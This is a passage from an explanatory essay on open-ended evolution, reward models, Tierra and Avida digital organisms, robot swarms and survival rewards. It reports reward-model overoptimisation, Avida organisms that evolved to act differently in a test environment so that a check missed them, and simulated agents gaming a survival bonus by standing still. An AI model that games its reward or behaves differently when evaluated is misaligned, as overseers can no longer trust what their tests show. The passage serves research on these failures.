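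Picbreeder users evolved recognisable faces, cars and butterflies this way. According to Lehman and Stanley, the recent ancestors of these images usually looked like something else, and users had chosen them for other reasons. Users who tried to evolve a particular kind of image often failed. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley set finished Picbreeder images as targets, and the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again.

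These results fit the argument about stepping stones, but the comparison favours Picbreeder. Its users kept a car because one turned up, and they would have been as happy with many other pictures, while the later runs had to reproduce one exact image. The results show that people can find something interesting without choosing it in advance, but not that someone who needs a picture of a car will get one.

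People's choices can also teach a system a goal that nobody can write down. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to give each clip a total reward, *R*, that predicted their answers:

*P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))*

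If clip A's total reward is 2 higher than clip B's, the model predicts that a person will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on the model's rewards, while people kept comparing new clips. Developers later used this approach to train language models to follow instructions.

The reward model is an objective function, even though no person wrote it. It assigns a number to every clip, whether or not people's preferences fit a single scale. If people prefer clip A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly, no set of scores can match their choices, just as none could for the board-game programs. The closest fit gives all three clips the same score, which hides people's clear preferences within each pair.

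A model can also predict most judgements well and still be a poor target for optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one model in place of human judges and trained a second, the reward model, on its judgements. They then optimised a language model's answers against the reward model, in one method by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As they optimised harder, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the judge model's scores rose at first and then fell, because strong optimisation favoured answers on which the two disagreed. Learning from preferences therefore does not guarantee that the highest-scoring behaviour is the one people would choose.

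### Evolving the rewards

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, cite over-optimisation as one reason to look for rewards in another way. Their system, from Google DeepMind, evolves a population of pairs, each with a reward written as a short program and a policy trained on that reward. One language model, the Planner, suggests new kinds of behaviour based on the surviving pairs. Another, the Mutator, turns each suggestion into a reward program, and a new policy learns from it.

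The system tests every policy on every reward in the population. A policy-reward pair survives only if its policy does at least as well on its own reward as every other policy does, and better than a policy that acts at random. A reward that is the same whatever an agent does would fail, because no policy could beat the random one. But the rule can also remove a sensible reward. Suppose one pair has a reward for jumping high and another has a reward for running fast, and the running policy jumps higher than the jumping policy. The system then removes the jumping policy and its reward, even though the running policy does better on that reward.

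Similarly, in one run of a card game, a policy trained on arithmetic patterns also did well on other rewards and displaced several specialists, which left the population less varied. The Planner and Mutator then produced new rewards that restored some variety.

Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats on the card game, which had no set task, and on three simulated bodies, with three runs in each environment. One of the bodies, a two-dimensional cheetah, learned to gallop backwards. The researchers compared the full system with a version without the Planner and with one that generated each reward independently. On a measure of how differently the final policies scored across the rewards, Habitats averaged 0.38, against 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 with independent rewards. But each method used its own rewards for this measure, so the three figures are not on the same scale.

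They also measured how good policies were at their own rewards. Habitats had the highest average at the end, 0.85 against 0.82 without the Planner, but the version without the Planner did better on average over all generations. A policy scores exactly 1 on this measure if it is the best in the population at its own reward, so a high score is little evidence that the reward was worth pursuing.

A better test used ten card tasks that the researchers had fixed before evolution began. A controller learned to switch between 15 policies from the final populations, and was compared with a policy trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using Habitats policies won 62 per cent of the comparisons, against 53 per cent for policies evolved without the Planner and 47 per cent for those from independent rewards. With ten tasks and three runs, the lead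 over the version without the Planner is two or three comparisons out of 30. The episode counts also exclude the training used to evolve the policies.

All three versions used the same survival rule, so the experiments are evidence about the Planner, not the rule. The choice of language model also mattered. In the card game, the final population was more than twice as diverse with Gemini 4 Argon as with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The survival rule ensures that a reward is learnable and that its policy is the best available for it, but not that the behaviour is useful to anyone. Bolouri and colleagues say that any use outside simulations would need independent evaluation and human approval before deployment.

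### Whether novelty is an objective

Novelty search scores each candidate for novelty and breeds from the highest scorers, so an obvious objection is that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley themselves write that the algorithm "explicitly maximizes novelty". They answer that an objective, in the usual evolutionary computing sense, describes where in the search space the search should go. Novelty favours no particular region, because it depends on what the search has already found and so changes constantly. It also has little to do with the task. The designers' choices limit what the search can find without aiming it at anything.

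Novelty is not a fixed quantity. The robot that stopped at 9 metres scored well only until others had stopped near the same place, so scores from different rounds cannot be compared. The archive keeps growing, as the records of any search would if none were deleted. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.

The claim that the choices do not direct the search is weaker. Lehman and Stanley described a robot by where it stopped because they wanted a robot that could reach a certain place. They did not give the algorithm that place, but they did make final position the behaviour that counted. A threshold can include even more of the goal. A minimal criterion method could require a robot to stop inside the maze, which only rules out irrelevant behaviour, or to stop within five units of the goal, which is the complete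 task.

The designers also need the goal to decide when to stop the search. Novelty search checks whether each robot has solved the maze, although this does not affect which robots breed. Without that check, the search would continue past the solution and collect robots that stopped in slightly different places. Habitats also used explicit goals when its controller trained on the ten card tasks, each with its own reward. Both methods can explore without a stated goal, but someone who wants a particular result still has to specify it before choosing what to keep.

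## Digital organisms whose only task was to copy themselves

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves. He hoped they would become more varied and complex, but he gave them no task or score. In Schmidgall and Hays's pole-balancing experiment, the simulator copied each network, but a Tierra program contains the instructions that copy it, so its method of reproduction can also evolve. Ray argues in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that a simulator that does the copying must also fix the mechanism of selection in advance, which rules out ways of succeeding that nobody has thought of.

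### What Ray wrote and what he left to selection

Tierra's memory can hold 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a stretch of it and has its own simulated processor, which executes the program's instructions in order. Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end and uses their positions to calculate its length. It then reserves a free stretch of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and repeats the copying for as long as it exists. Each copy runs as a separate program.

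Ray also wrote the rules of the world. Programs take turns using the processor. A program can read and execute another program's instructions but can't overwrite them. When the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back. A program moves forward when it makes an error and can move back when it succeeds at one of two difficult instructions, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. Mutations come from random changes to the memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, and from copying errors, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

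A computer can apply all these rules without further judgement. Ray left the rest to selection, including which programs multiplied, how they copied themselves and how they used one another. He told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he had otherwise fixed only the "physics and chemistry" of the programs' world.

That physics strongly influenced the result, however. The time a program gets in each turn is proportional to *Lᵖ*, where *L* is its length and *p* is a number that Ray chose. A program twice as long takes roughly twice as long to copy. If *p* is 0, all programs get the same time, so one with 40 instructions can copy itself about twice as often as one with 80. If *p* is 1, the longer program gets twice the time and the advantage disappears. If *p* is above 1, longer programs have the advantage. Ray never scored a program for its length, but short programs multiplied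 when the setting favoured them, and in one run where it favoured long programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

### Parasites, hosts and cheats

Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened. According to Lehman et al., complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

The first parasites could arise from a single mutation. Programs find parts of their own code by searching for short marker patterns. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying code and 1110 marks the end of the program, so changing one digit turns the first marker into the second. A program with this mutation measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring have only those first 45, without the copying code. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but they search for copying code a few hundred instructions in each direction.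 If they find a neighbour's copying code, they run it and copy themselves.

Other types followed, each of which depended on the types already there:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying code |
| First parasites | 45 | With a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant hosts | 79 | With their own code, which the first parasites could not exploit for long |
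| Later parasites | 51 | With the help of the resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasites | 80 | With their own code, and with processor time taken from parasites |
| Social programs | 61 | Only next to similar programs |
| Cheats | 27 | By taking control from social programs |

When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Social programs then evolved. They saved space by relying on a neighbour to pass control back to them at one point in the cycle, but a cheat located between two of them could intercept control as it passed.

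Programs also became more efficient. The shortest replicator in Ray, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, has 22 instructions and copies itself in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, which reduced the time it spent on checking and jumping back. Human programmers use the same technique. The program had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time.

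### Success that depends on the neighbours

How well each of these programs reproduces depends on the other programs around it. A 45-instruction parasite leaves no offspring on its own. Among ancestors, it multiplies faster than they do if the world favours short programs. As ancestors become rare, most parasites are too far from any copying code to find it. Each failed search counts as an error and moves the parasite towards the front of the reaper's queue. Once most of the parasites have died, the ancestors recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Among resistant hosts, the parasite spreads a little and then dies out.

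Ray writes, figuratively, that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". What a program has to do to multiply depends on the programs around it, which evolved by the same process. This is frequency dependence, as in rock-paper-scissors, except that mutation keeps adding new moves. Efficiency at self-copying cannot be the fixed quantity that selection increases, because the parasite would rank last by that measure, below every ancestor it outcompeted.

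Parasites also changed which hosts survived. Ray put together a community of hosts of 20 different lengths and switched mutation off. After about 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own.

Selection among programs did not protect the population either. Two communities died out after their programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. With one copying error per 2,000 instructions, about one in 25 copies of an 80-instruction program contains an error, compared with about half the copies of a 1,400-instruction program. Ray suggests that no program could still copy itself reliably, and that the last ones left only sterile offspring.

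### Paying organisms for tasks

Tierra's organisms did no useful work for their designer. Avida, a later platform for digital organisms, lets experimenters reward specific tasks. Its organisms copy themselves as Tierra's do, but they can get extra processor time by performing logic tasks on 32-bit strings.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves. The ancestral organism had 50 instructions and could copy itself but perform no tasks. The experiment rewarded nine tasks, each only once in an organism's life. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. An output with even one wrong digit earns nothing. The only logic operation among the available instructions is *nand*, so organisms have to build all the others from it. If a task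 needs at least *n* uses of *nand*, performing it multiplies an organism's processor time by 2ⁿ. The simplest tasks need one use, which doubles the time, and EQU needs five, which multiplies it by 32. The rewards multiply each other, so an organism that performs all nine tasks gets about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

When all nine tasks were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler tasks, testing 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once under every combination. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent could be due to chance. But when they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it.

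So some intermediate steps had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, but no particular one was essential. When EQU was the only rewarded task, an organism with half of the necessary code copied itself no faster than one with none of it, so selection didn't preserve the half-finished code. The designers didn't have to specify the route to EQU, but they had to know enough about the problem to reward abilities that could lead to it.

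The routes to EQU were indirect. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler ability and cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. Yet EQU depended on that harmful mutation. When the researchers undid it in the first organism that could perform EQU, the organism lost the ability.

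Avida comes closer than Tierra to having a fixed quantity for selection to raise. Lenski and colleagues calculated an organism's expected rate of copying by multiplying its copying efficiency by its rewards for tasks. This rate did not depend on what the organism's neighbours could do. They could compute it because they had set the rewards themselves. These rewards served the designers' purposes and worked like a written objective.

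### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, one of Lenski's co-authors, ran into trouble with the link between tasks and copying when he studied how organisms cope with high mutation rates (Lehman et al.). An organism can do well at high mutation rates because it performs tasks and so copies itself faster, or because mutations do it little harm, as in the "survival of the flattest". Ofria wanted to study only the second effect, so he tried to stop copying rates from improving.

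He made the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they seemed not to reproduce in the test and the system kept them. In the normal environment, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

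Ofria then changed the test so that its inputs were randomized like those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test, and those that got through copied themselves faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the population ran, and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

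Mutation and selection can produce this behavior without any organism knowing about the test or planning for it. Organisms in Avida already read inputs for their tasks, so a mutation can accidentally make copying depend on an input. Suppose that 10,000 mutants would copy themselves faster in the normal environment. If 9,999 of them also do so in the test, the system deletes them. The last one happens to stop copying when it reads the test's inputs, so it survives, and its speed in the normal environment then spreads its descendants through the population. Stopping like this would be a useless defect in nearly any other setting, but Ofria's procedure made it an advantage by removing every faster mutant that lacked it.

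The random behaviour can spread in the same way, even though a mutant that performs a task nine times out of ten will pass only about one test in ten. With enough mutants, some are likely to pass, and their exact copies were exempt because the system tested organisms only when they mutated.

Ofria wanted to delete whatever copied itself faster, but his selection rule deleted only what copied itself faster in the test. His second test still measured each mutant only briefly and apart from the population. His final method worked because it measured copying speed in the population itself. The story comes from a collection that its editors picked from 90 submissions for their surprise value, so it is good evidence that selection can produce this behaviour but weak evidence of how often it does.

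### Why complexity stalls

Ray hoped that Tierra would set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared within a short period of geological time. Variety did increase, and one run of 2.56 billion instructions produced programs of 1,180 different lengths. But program length also tended to settle. In the runs where programs became shorter, each run reached a minimum length that it could not get below however long it continued. The minimum was 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others. When length gave no advantage, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps, and then stayed in that range, apart from the communities that died.

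A digital organism with a longer genome is not necessarily more complex. Lehman et al. describe Avida organisms whose genomes doubled in length without giving them any new ability. After each pass, the organism's copying loop checked whether it had reached the end of the genome. If a mutation added a second copy instruction to the loop, and the genome had an odd number of instructions, the loop could skip past the end and copy everything again.

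Selection can remove the variation that further evolution needs. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, expecting better results, the organisms evolved to have no mutations. Most mutations do harm, so an organism that copies itself perfectly has better offspring on average, but its descendants can no longer adapt. A richer world would not solve this problem, but it disappears when selection does not act only on short-term improvements.

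Researchers disagree about what to change to keep digital evolution from stalling. Ray acknowledged that Tierra's physical environment was simple, with uniform memory and evenly shared processor time, but he thought organisms adapting to one another would create an ever-growing range of new challenges. Tierra's parasites and cheats partly support this view, but many of them succeeded by losing code and relying on a neighbour's.

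Avida's tasks made its environment richer, and more complex abilities evolved as a result. But once an organism can perform all nine tasks, it can gain a further advantage only by copying itself more efficiently. A longer list of tasks would only delay that point.

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, simulated thousands of agents, each with a neural network, looking for food on a large grid. Some regions are more fertile than others, and food grows back faster where there is more food nearby, so the agents keep changing the environment their offspring live in. An agent dies if its energy falls too low and reproduces if it keeps its energy high enough for long enough. The researchers set no tasks or rewards and did not reset the world during a run of a million time steps.

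Two strategies evolved and coexisted. Some agents travelled in straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed near a patch of food and left some of it to spread. When Hamon and colleagues tested 50 agents separately, nine ate less readily where food was plentiful than where it was scarce. In an earlier study of a similar world, one strategy took over. But that study used simpler agents and let them reproduce according to a fitness score, so the difference in results may not be due to the environment.

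The result is also fragile. Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, and the main analysis covers one of the other two. Hamon and colleagues present the result as a hint of open-ended evolution. Two lasting strategies are more than many such worlds produce, but showing that complexity keeps growing would require a series of new abilities that build on earlier ones.

The computer scientist Lance Williams changed how the organisms reproduced instead of changing their environment. Nearly 20 years after Ray's work on Tierra, Williams wrote that programs which reproduce by copying themselves had evolved only "degenerate" methods of reproduction. His own programs reproduce by compiling their source code, or translating it into a form a machine can run. One of them evolved into a descendant that was both more complex and more efficient. If Williams is right, a richer environment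 may not help organisms whose way of reproducing makes it easier to lose machinery than to gain it.

Google DeepMind's Habitats (2026) uses language models outside the population to keep writing new rewards, so it does not rely on either remedy alone. These rewards give evolution new challenges that a fixed list of tasks would not, but the challenges depend on what the language models can generate, and the survival rule still does not select for increasing complexity.

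## Robot swarms that had to survive and also do a job

Robot swarms allow a more direct test than Tierra or Avida of whether survival can replace a task, because researchers can evolve the same robots with and without a task and measure how much of the job they do. In embodied evolution, robots evolve while they operate, and each runs its own part of the algorithm without a central computer. The distinction between viability and usefulness matters here because a robot in a mine or on the seabed has to keep its battery charged and avoid getting stuck, but its owners sent it there to do something else.

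### Spreading without a score

*Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, by Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, introduced mEDEA, an algorithm that gives robots no task and no score. Each robot carries a genome, a list of numbers that sets the weights of the neural network steering it. As the robot moves, it broadcasts its genome over a short range and stores the genomes it receives from others. At the end of a fixed lifetime, it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it slightly and starts a new life with it. A robot that has received no genomes stands still until a passing robot transmits one.

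The robots never compare genomes, but a genome that reaches more robots has more chances of being the random pick. If each genome counts once in every robot's store, the number of copies it can expect is

*copies = Σ 1/nⱼ*

where the sum runs over the robots that received it and *nⱼ* is the number of genomes that robot *j* has stored. A genome that reaches six robots with three stored genomes each can expect two copies, while one that reaches a single such robot can expect a third of a copy. Robots that stand still or get stuck against a wall meet few others, so their genomes tend to die out. Selection therefore favours moving around and avoiding obstacles, although nobody wrote either into the algorithm.

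If every robot received the genomes of all the others, each genome would average exactly one copy, whatever its robot did. Bredeche and colleagues point out that selection would then stop and the population would change only by chance. The formula also implies that average success can never exceed one copy per robot, however good the robots become at meeting each other, because each robot adopts at most one genome.

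In the main experiment, 100 simulated robots evolved for 75 generations without needing energy, then for 75 generations in which they had to collect food. A robot that ran out of energy stopped and lost its genome. Food grew back more slowly when more than half of the robots were active, so the arena could not support all 100. The number of active robots fell when the robots began to need food but soon recovered, and the population died out in only three of 100 runs. The robots learned to avoid obstacles in the first phase but explored little until the second, when they travelled long distances and sometimes steered towards food. They collected about as much energy as they used, perhaps because looking for more food would have left less time for meeting other robots.

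To test whether later genomes were better at spreading, Bredeche and colleagues took ten genomes from different generations, put each into ten robots, and let them compete for 100 generations without mutation. Across more than 1,000 of these contests, genomes from later generations survived better on average than early ones. So the genomes did get better at spreading, even though their average success could not keep rising.

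That improvement need not be useful to anybody. In another experiment, the arena contained a "sun" that gave the robots no energy or other benefit, and moved to the opposite side every 50 generations. Each robot could sense the sun's distance and direction. The researchers examined one run for each of 213 combinations of swarm size and broadcast range. In 59 per cent of these runs the robots gathered at the sun, in 8 per cent they gathered away from it, and in 20 per cent they died out. Among runs with at least 50 robots, 85 per cent ended with the whole swarm heading for the sun. The sun was a good place to meet and exchange genomes, provided the other robots went there too. Gathering there is nearly the opposite of what a user would want from a swarm meant to spread out and monitor the arena.

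Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet (2014), in *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, measured how well robots do a task with and without selection for it. They gave 50 simulated robots 150 items to collect and ran a variant of mEDEA 30 times with each of four ways of choosing a stored genome. When the choice was random, the robots collected more items over time, but only because they ran over them by chance while moving around. When the choice depended on how many items a genome's robot had collected, the robots learned to steer towards the items. Always choosing the genome with the most items worked best.

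### Adding a task to survival

MONEE (Multi-Objective aNd open-Ended Evolution) spreads genomes from robot to robot as mEDEA does, but task performance affects which of the received genomes a robot adopts. Haasdijk and colleagues tested it with 100 simulated e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots, in an arena with 150 green and 150 red pucks. A robot collected a puck by driving over it, and a new one immediately appeared elsewhere. Collecting each colour was a separate task, and the robots had separate sensors for each. The genome consisted of 54 network weights.

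Each robot was active for about 2,000 time steps and earned a credit for every puck. It then stood still for 200 steps as an "egg", receiving genomes from passing robots along with the credits each robot had earned so far. At the end of this phase, it ranked the genomes by credits and picked one at random, with higher-ranked genomes more likely to be chosen. Robots passed on a copy of their credits with their genome, so they kept all their credits when they reproduced.

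With two tasks, the egg also needs a way to compare green credits with red ones. MONEE uses an exchange rate that makes credits worth more when they are scarce:

*Rₜ = C / Cₜ*

Here *Cₜ* is the number of credits for task *t* among all the genomes the egg has received, and *C* is the number of credits for all tasks. Suppose an egg receives two genomes, one with 12 green credits and the other with three green and five red. There are 15 green credits and five red, so a green credit is worth 20/15, or 1.33, and a red one is worth 20/5, or 4. The first genome scores 16 and the second scores 24, so the second ranks higher even though its robot collected eight pucks and the other collected 12. Haasdijk and colleagues call this weighting a market mechanism.

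The researchers ran each version of the experiment 64 times for a million time steps. With task selection, the robots collected few pucks for the first 100,000 steps, then learned quickly and were still improving at the end. When the eggs chose genomes at random, as in mEDEA, the robots collected far fewer pucks. The researchers measured the swarm's viability by how many genomes the eggs received, and task selection did not reduce it. Both versions levelled off at about 40 genomes per 1,000 steps.

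Selection pressure changed during the runs even though the rule did not. At first, neither distance travelled nor pucks collected made much difference to how many offspring a robot had. Then robots that travelled further began to have more offspring, and once nearly all of them travelled far, the number of pucks mattered more. The two pressures are hard to separate because a robot that collects more pucks usually travels further.

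The market mechanism made no appreciable difference to the number of pucks collected. Without pressure to specialise, the robots collected about as many green pucks as red ones, with or without the market. The market affected this balance when the researchers slowed down robots that collected both colours. A robot that collected only one colour moved at full speed, and one that collected equal numbers of each moved at half speed. Most populations without the market then collected almost only one colour, while those with it collected roughly equal amounts of both, mainly because individual robots kept collecting both despite the loss of speed. When the researchers increased the penalty so much that robots had to specialise, the market failed, and most populations concentrated on one colour instead of dividing into two groups of specialists.

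Haasdijk and colleagues also made green pucks worth up to 100 times as many credits as red ones. The robots collected somewhat more green pucks but still put considerable effort into red ones. The researchers conclude that designers do not have to balance the rewards for different tasks carefully. Under their formula, a constant premium should make no difference, because it multiplies a genome's green credits and the total green credits by the same factor. The formula gives every task the same total weight, which suits a user who wants both jobs done equally well, but a user who needs green pucks far more than red ones would have to change it.

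### When the job shortens or lengthens life

Viability and usefulness hardly conflicted in the first MONEE experiments, because robots had to move around both to spread their genomes and to collect pucks. In some set-ups the task even helps robots reproduce. An early experiment by Richard Watson and colleagues gave all the robots the same target to find, which brought them close enough to exchange genomes. But a job may also drain batteries or risk damage.

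Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, made the pucks poisonous, so that each one a robot collected reduced its remaining lifetime by a fixed percentage. Different versions of the experiment used 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, a robot with 1,000 steps left would have 900 after one puck and 810 after a second. At 50 per cent, five pucks in quick succession would leave it with 31. The experiment used one type of puck and ran each version 32 times.

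The robots learned to avoid poisonous pucks when eggs chose genomes at random, but kept collecting them when eggs selected for the task. Under task selection, robots collected pucks about as fast while active at poison levels up to 20 per cent as they did when the pucks were harmless. The rate fell noticeably only at 50 per cent, and even then they collected far more pucks than robots in control runs with harmless pucks and no task.

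This surprised Haasdijk, because robots with shorter lives spread their genomes less. To explain it, he measured selection pressure as the correlation between a robot's behaviour and its number of offspring. In the control runs, the correlation between distance travelled and offspring was only about 0.1. The correlation between pucks and offspring was clearly higher at poison levels up to 20 per cent and slightly higher at 50 per cent. The comparison is rough because distance and pucks are different measures, but it fits the robots' behaviour.

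How the eggs selected genomes probably contributed to this result. Each egg compared two of the genomes it had received and kept the one whose robot had collected more pucks. In a swarm of collectors, a robot that avoided pucks could live long and reach many eggs, but its genome would lose almost every comparison. With weaker task selection, selection pressure from the environment might have dominated.

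In a later experiment, described in *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance* (Haasdijk, 2016), the robots chose genomes at random, and the only reward for picking up a puck was extra lifetime. The robots learned to pick up pucks, but larger rewards made them worse at it in every setting Haasdijk tried.

This was partly because longer lives gave robots fewer opportunities to spread their genomes. In MONEE, for example, a robot that is active for 2,000 steps and an egg for 200 spends one eleventh of its time receiving genomes. If every robot's active life doubled, that share would fall to one twenty-first, so an active robot would find fewer eggs around it. Haasdijk also found that larger rewards weakened selection pressure even when robots had opportunities to spread their genomes. He concludes that high rewards put too much emphasis on one aspect of behaviour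 and prevent evolution from exploring others.

In this experiment, living longer did not necessarily mean leaving more copies. MONEE's credits avoid the problem of longer lives because they affect only how eggs select genomes.

### How harsh the environment has to be

How strongly survival shapes behaviour depends on how hard it is to survive. In *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, Steyven (2017) studied this by varying the number of energy tokens in an arena and the energy each one gave. He tried hundreds of combinations with swarms of 50, 75 and 100 robots, and measured the energy the robots collected minus the energy they used. The results fell into four regions.

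| Region | What happened to the robots |
|---|---|
| Dead zone | The whole swarm died out within a few generations |
| Lean valley | Some robots survived to the end, but they used more energy than they collected |
| Neutral line | The robots collected about as much energy as they used |
| Excess energy | The robots collected more energy than they needed |

In the dead zone, the first genomes were random and mostly made robots spin on the spot, so they ran out of energy before better genomes could appear and spread. Where energy was plentiful, even poor collectors could survive, which left little pressure to develop new behaviour. Steyven recommends the neutral line for experiments, because robots there can survive but still benefit from behaving better. He ran each combination only five times, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

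The total amount of energy does not fully describe an environment either. An arena with 200 tokens worth 1,150 units each contains as much energy as one with 1,150 tokens worth 200 each, and both were close to the neutral line. But with 100 robots, the median age was 667 steps in the first arena and 1,059 in the second. The robots also kept meeting the same neighbours where tokens were rare, perhaps because they travelled in groups towards the same few tokens. They met more different robots where tokens were common, which suggests that they moved more randomly.

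Steyven, Hart and Paechter (2017), in *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms*, used the same kind of map for an arena that also contained an equal number of harmful tokens. The harmful tokens moved the neutral line, so that with tokens worth 1,150 units, the robots needed about 300 good ones to break even instead of 200. They note that Haasdijk's experiments with poisonous pucks used a single, arbitrarily chosen environment, so task selection might not outweigh survival in another one.

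Steyven's robots used a version of mEDEA with an explicit score, so his maps do not show the effect of survival alone. Each robot compared its energy balance with its neighbours' and broadcast the result with its genome, and genomes with higher scores were more likely to be drawn in the lottery at the end of a robot's life. In earlier experiments, Steyven had found that swarms with this score maintained their energy for longer than swarms using plain mEDEA, so an explicit score can help even when designers want only viability.

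### What the designers still had to decide

The designers left survival to the environment, so they didn't have to write a score for movement or obstacle avoidance. But they still chose how long a robot lived, how far it could broadcast and what could stop it, and these choices affected what evolved. In the MONEE experiments, for example, shorter lives greatly strengthened selection for collecting pucks, probably because robots that looked for pucks became easier to distinguish from those that ran into them by chance. A very short broadcast range weakened this selection.

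The designers also had to define what counted as doing the job. Each robot can easily count its own pucks, but scoring is harder when the whole swarm shares a goal. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* finds that all the studies it reviews with a robot task scored each robot separately. If every robot heads for the largest patch of food, each may be choosing sensibly for itself, but the swarm may bring back less than if some had gone elsewhere. To score robots on a shared goal, designers have to work out how much each one contributed, and the review finds no generally applicable way to do this while the robots are operating.

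When a robot "died" in the experiments with poisonous pucks, its body became an egg and soon started again with another genome. The swarm lost some working time but no machines, so the experiments also did not have to weigh the loss of a robot against the pucks collected. If collecting a puck could destroy a real robot, the owners would have to decide how many pucks a robot was worth and build that number into the selection rule.

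## Reinforcement learning agents rewarded for staying alive

In reinforcement learning, designers can reward survival directly by giving an agent 1 for every time step it stays alive. Each policy then has a score, the expected number of steps the agent survives, and training raises that score as it would any other. Tierra and mEDEA, by contrast, did not compute a score for how successful each program or genome was.

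### One point for every step

Suppose that an agent has the same chance *h* of dying in every step. It earns 1 for the current step and reaches the next one with probability 1 − *h*, where its prospects are the same as before. If *γ* is the discount on later rewards, the expected total *V* satisfies *V* = 1 + *γ*(1 − *h*)*V*, so

*V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))*

Suppose a delivery robot's *h* is 0.01 when it idles and 0.02 when it works. Without discounting (*γ* = 1), it can expect 100 steps if it idles and 50 if it works, so training on this reward teaches it to idle. Discounting narrows the gap, but at *γ* = 0.99 idling is still worth about 50.3 and working about 33.6.

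Designers can add a bonus *b* for each step of work, which multiplies the value of working by 1 + *b*. For working to be the better policy, *b* must exceed 1 without discounting, about 0.5 at *γ* = 0.99, and about 0.08 at *γ* = 0.9. The bonus determines how much survival time the robot will give up for work, and designers can't work out the right value from the survival reward. A bonus just above the threshold makes the robot work even if each breakdown costs its owners far more than the deliveries bring in.

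The survival reward also cannot rank two policies that never die. With discounting, both are worth 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 100 at *γ* = 0.99. Without it, both totals are infinite. A robot that delivers parcels safely forever ties with one that stays parked in a garage. In practice, policies can tie without surviving forever, because training usually uses episodes of limited length and all policies that last to the end of an episode earn the same.

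### Agents that stand still

Researchers who train simulated bodies to walk often add a survival bonus to the reward for moving forward. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes its effect in Humanoid, a standard test that awards 5 points per time step until the body falls over. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 time steps earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it falls forward at the end, it earns more than 5,000. Earlier researchers used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success, and a humanoid could pass the lower threshold by standing still for just over half of the 1,000 time steps.

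The method in that paper makes random changes to a simple policy and moves towards the ones that score well. It kept finding policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. A policy beginning to walk tends to fall early and lose the rest of the survival bonus, so small changes away from standing still usually lower the score. This makes the objective deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training, restored it for the final evaluation, and raised the threshold for success to 6,000.

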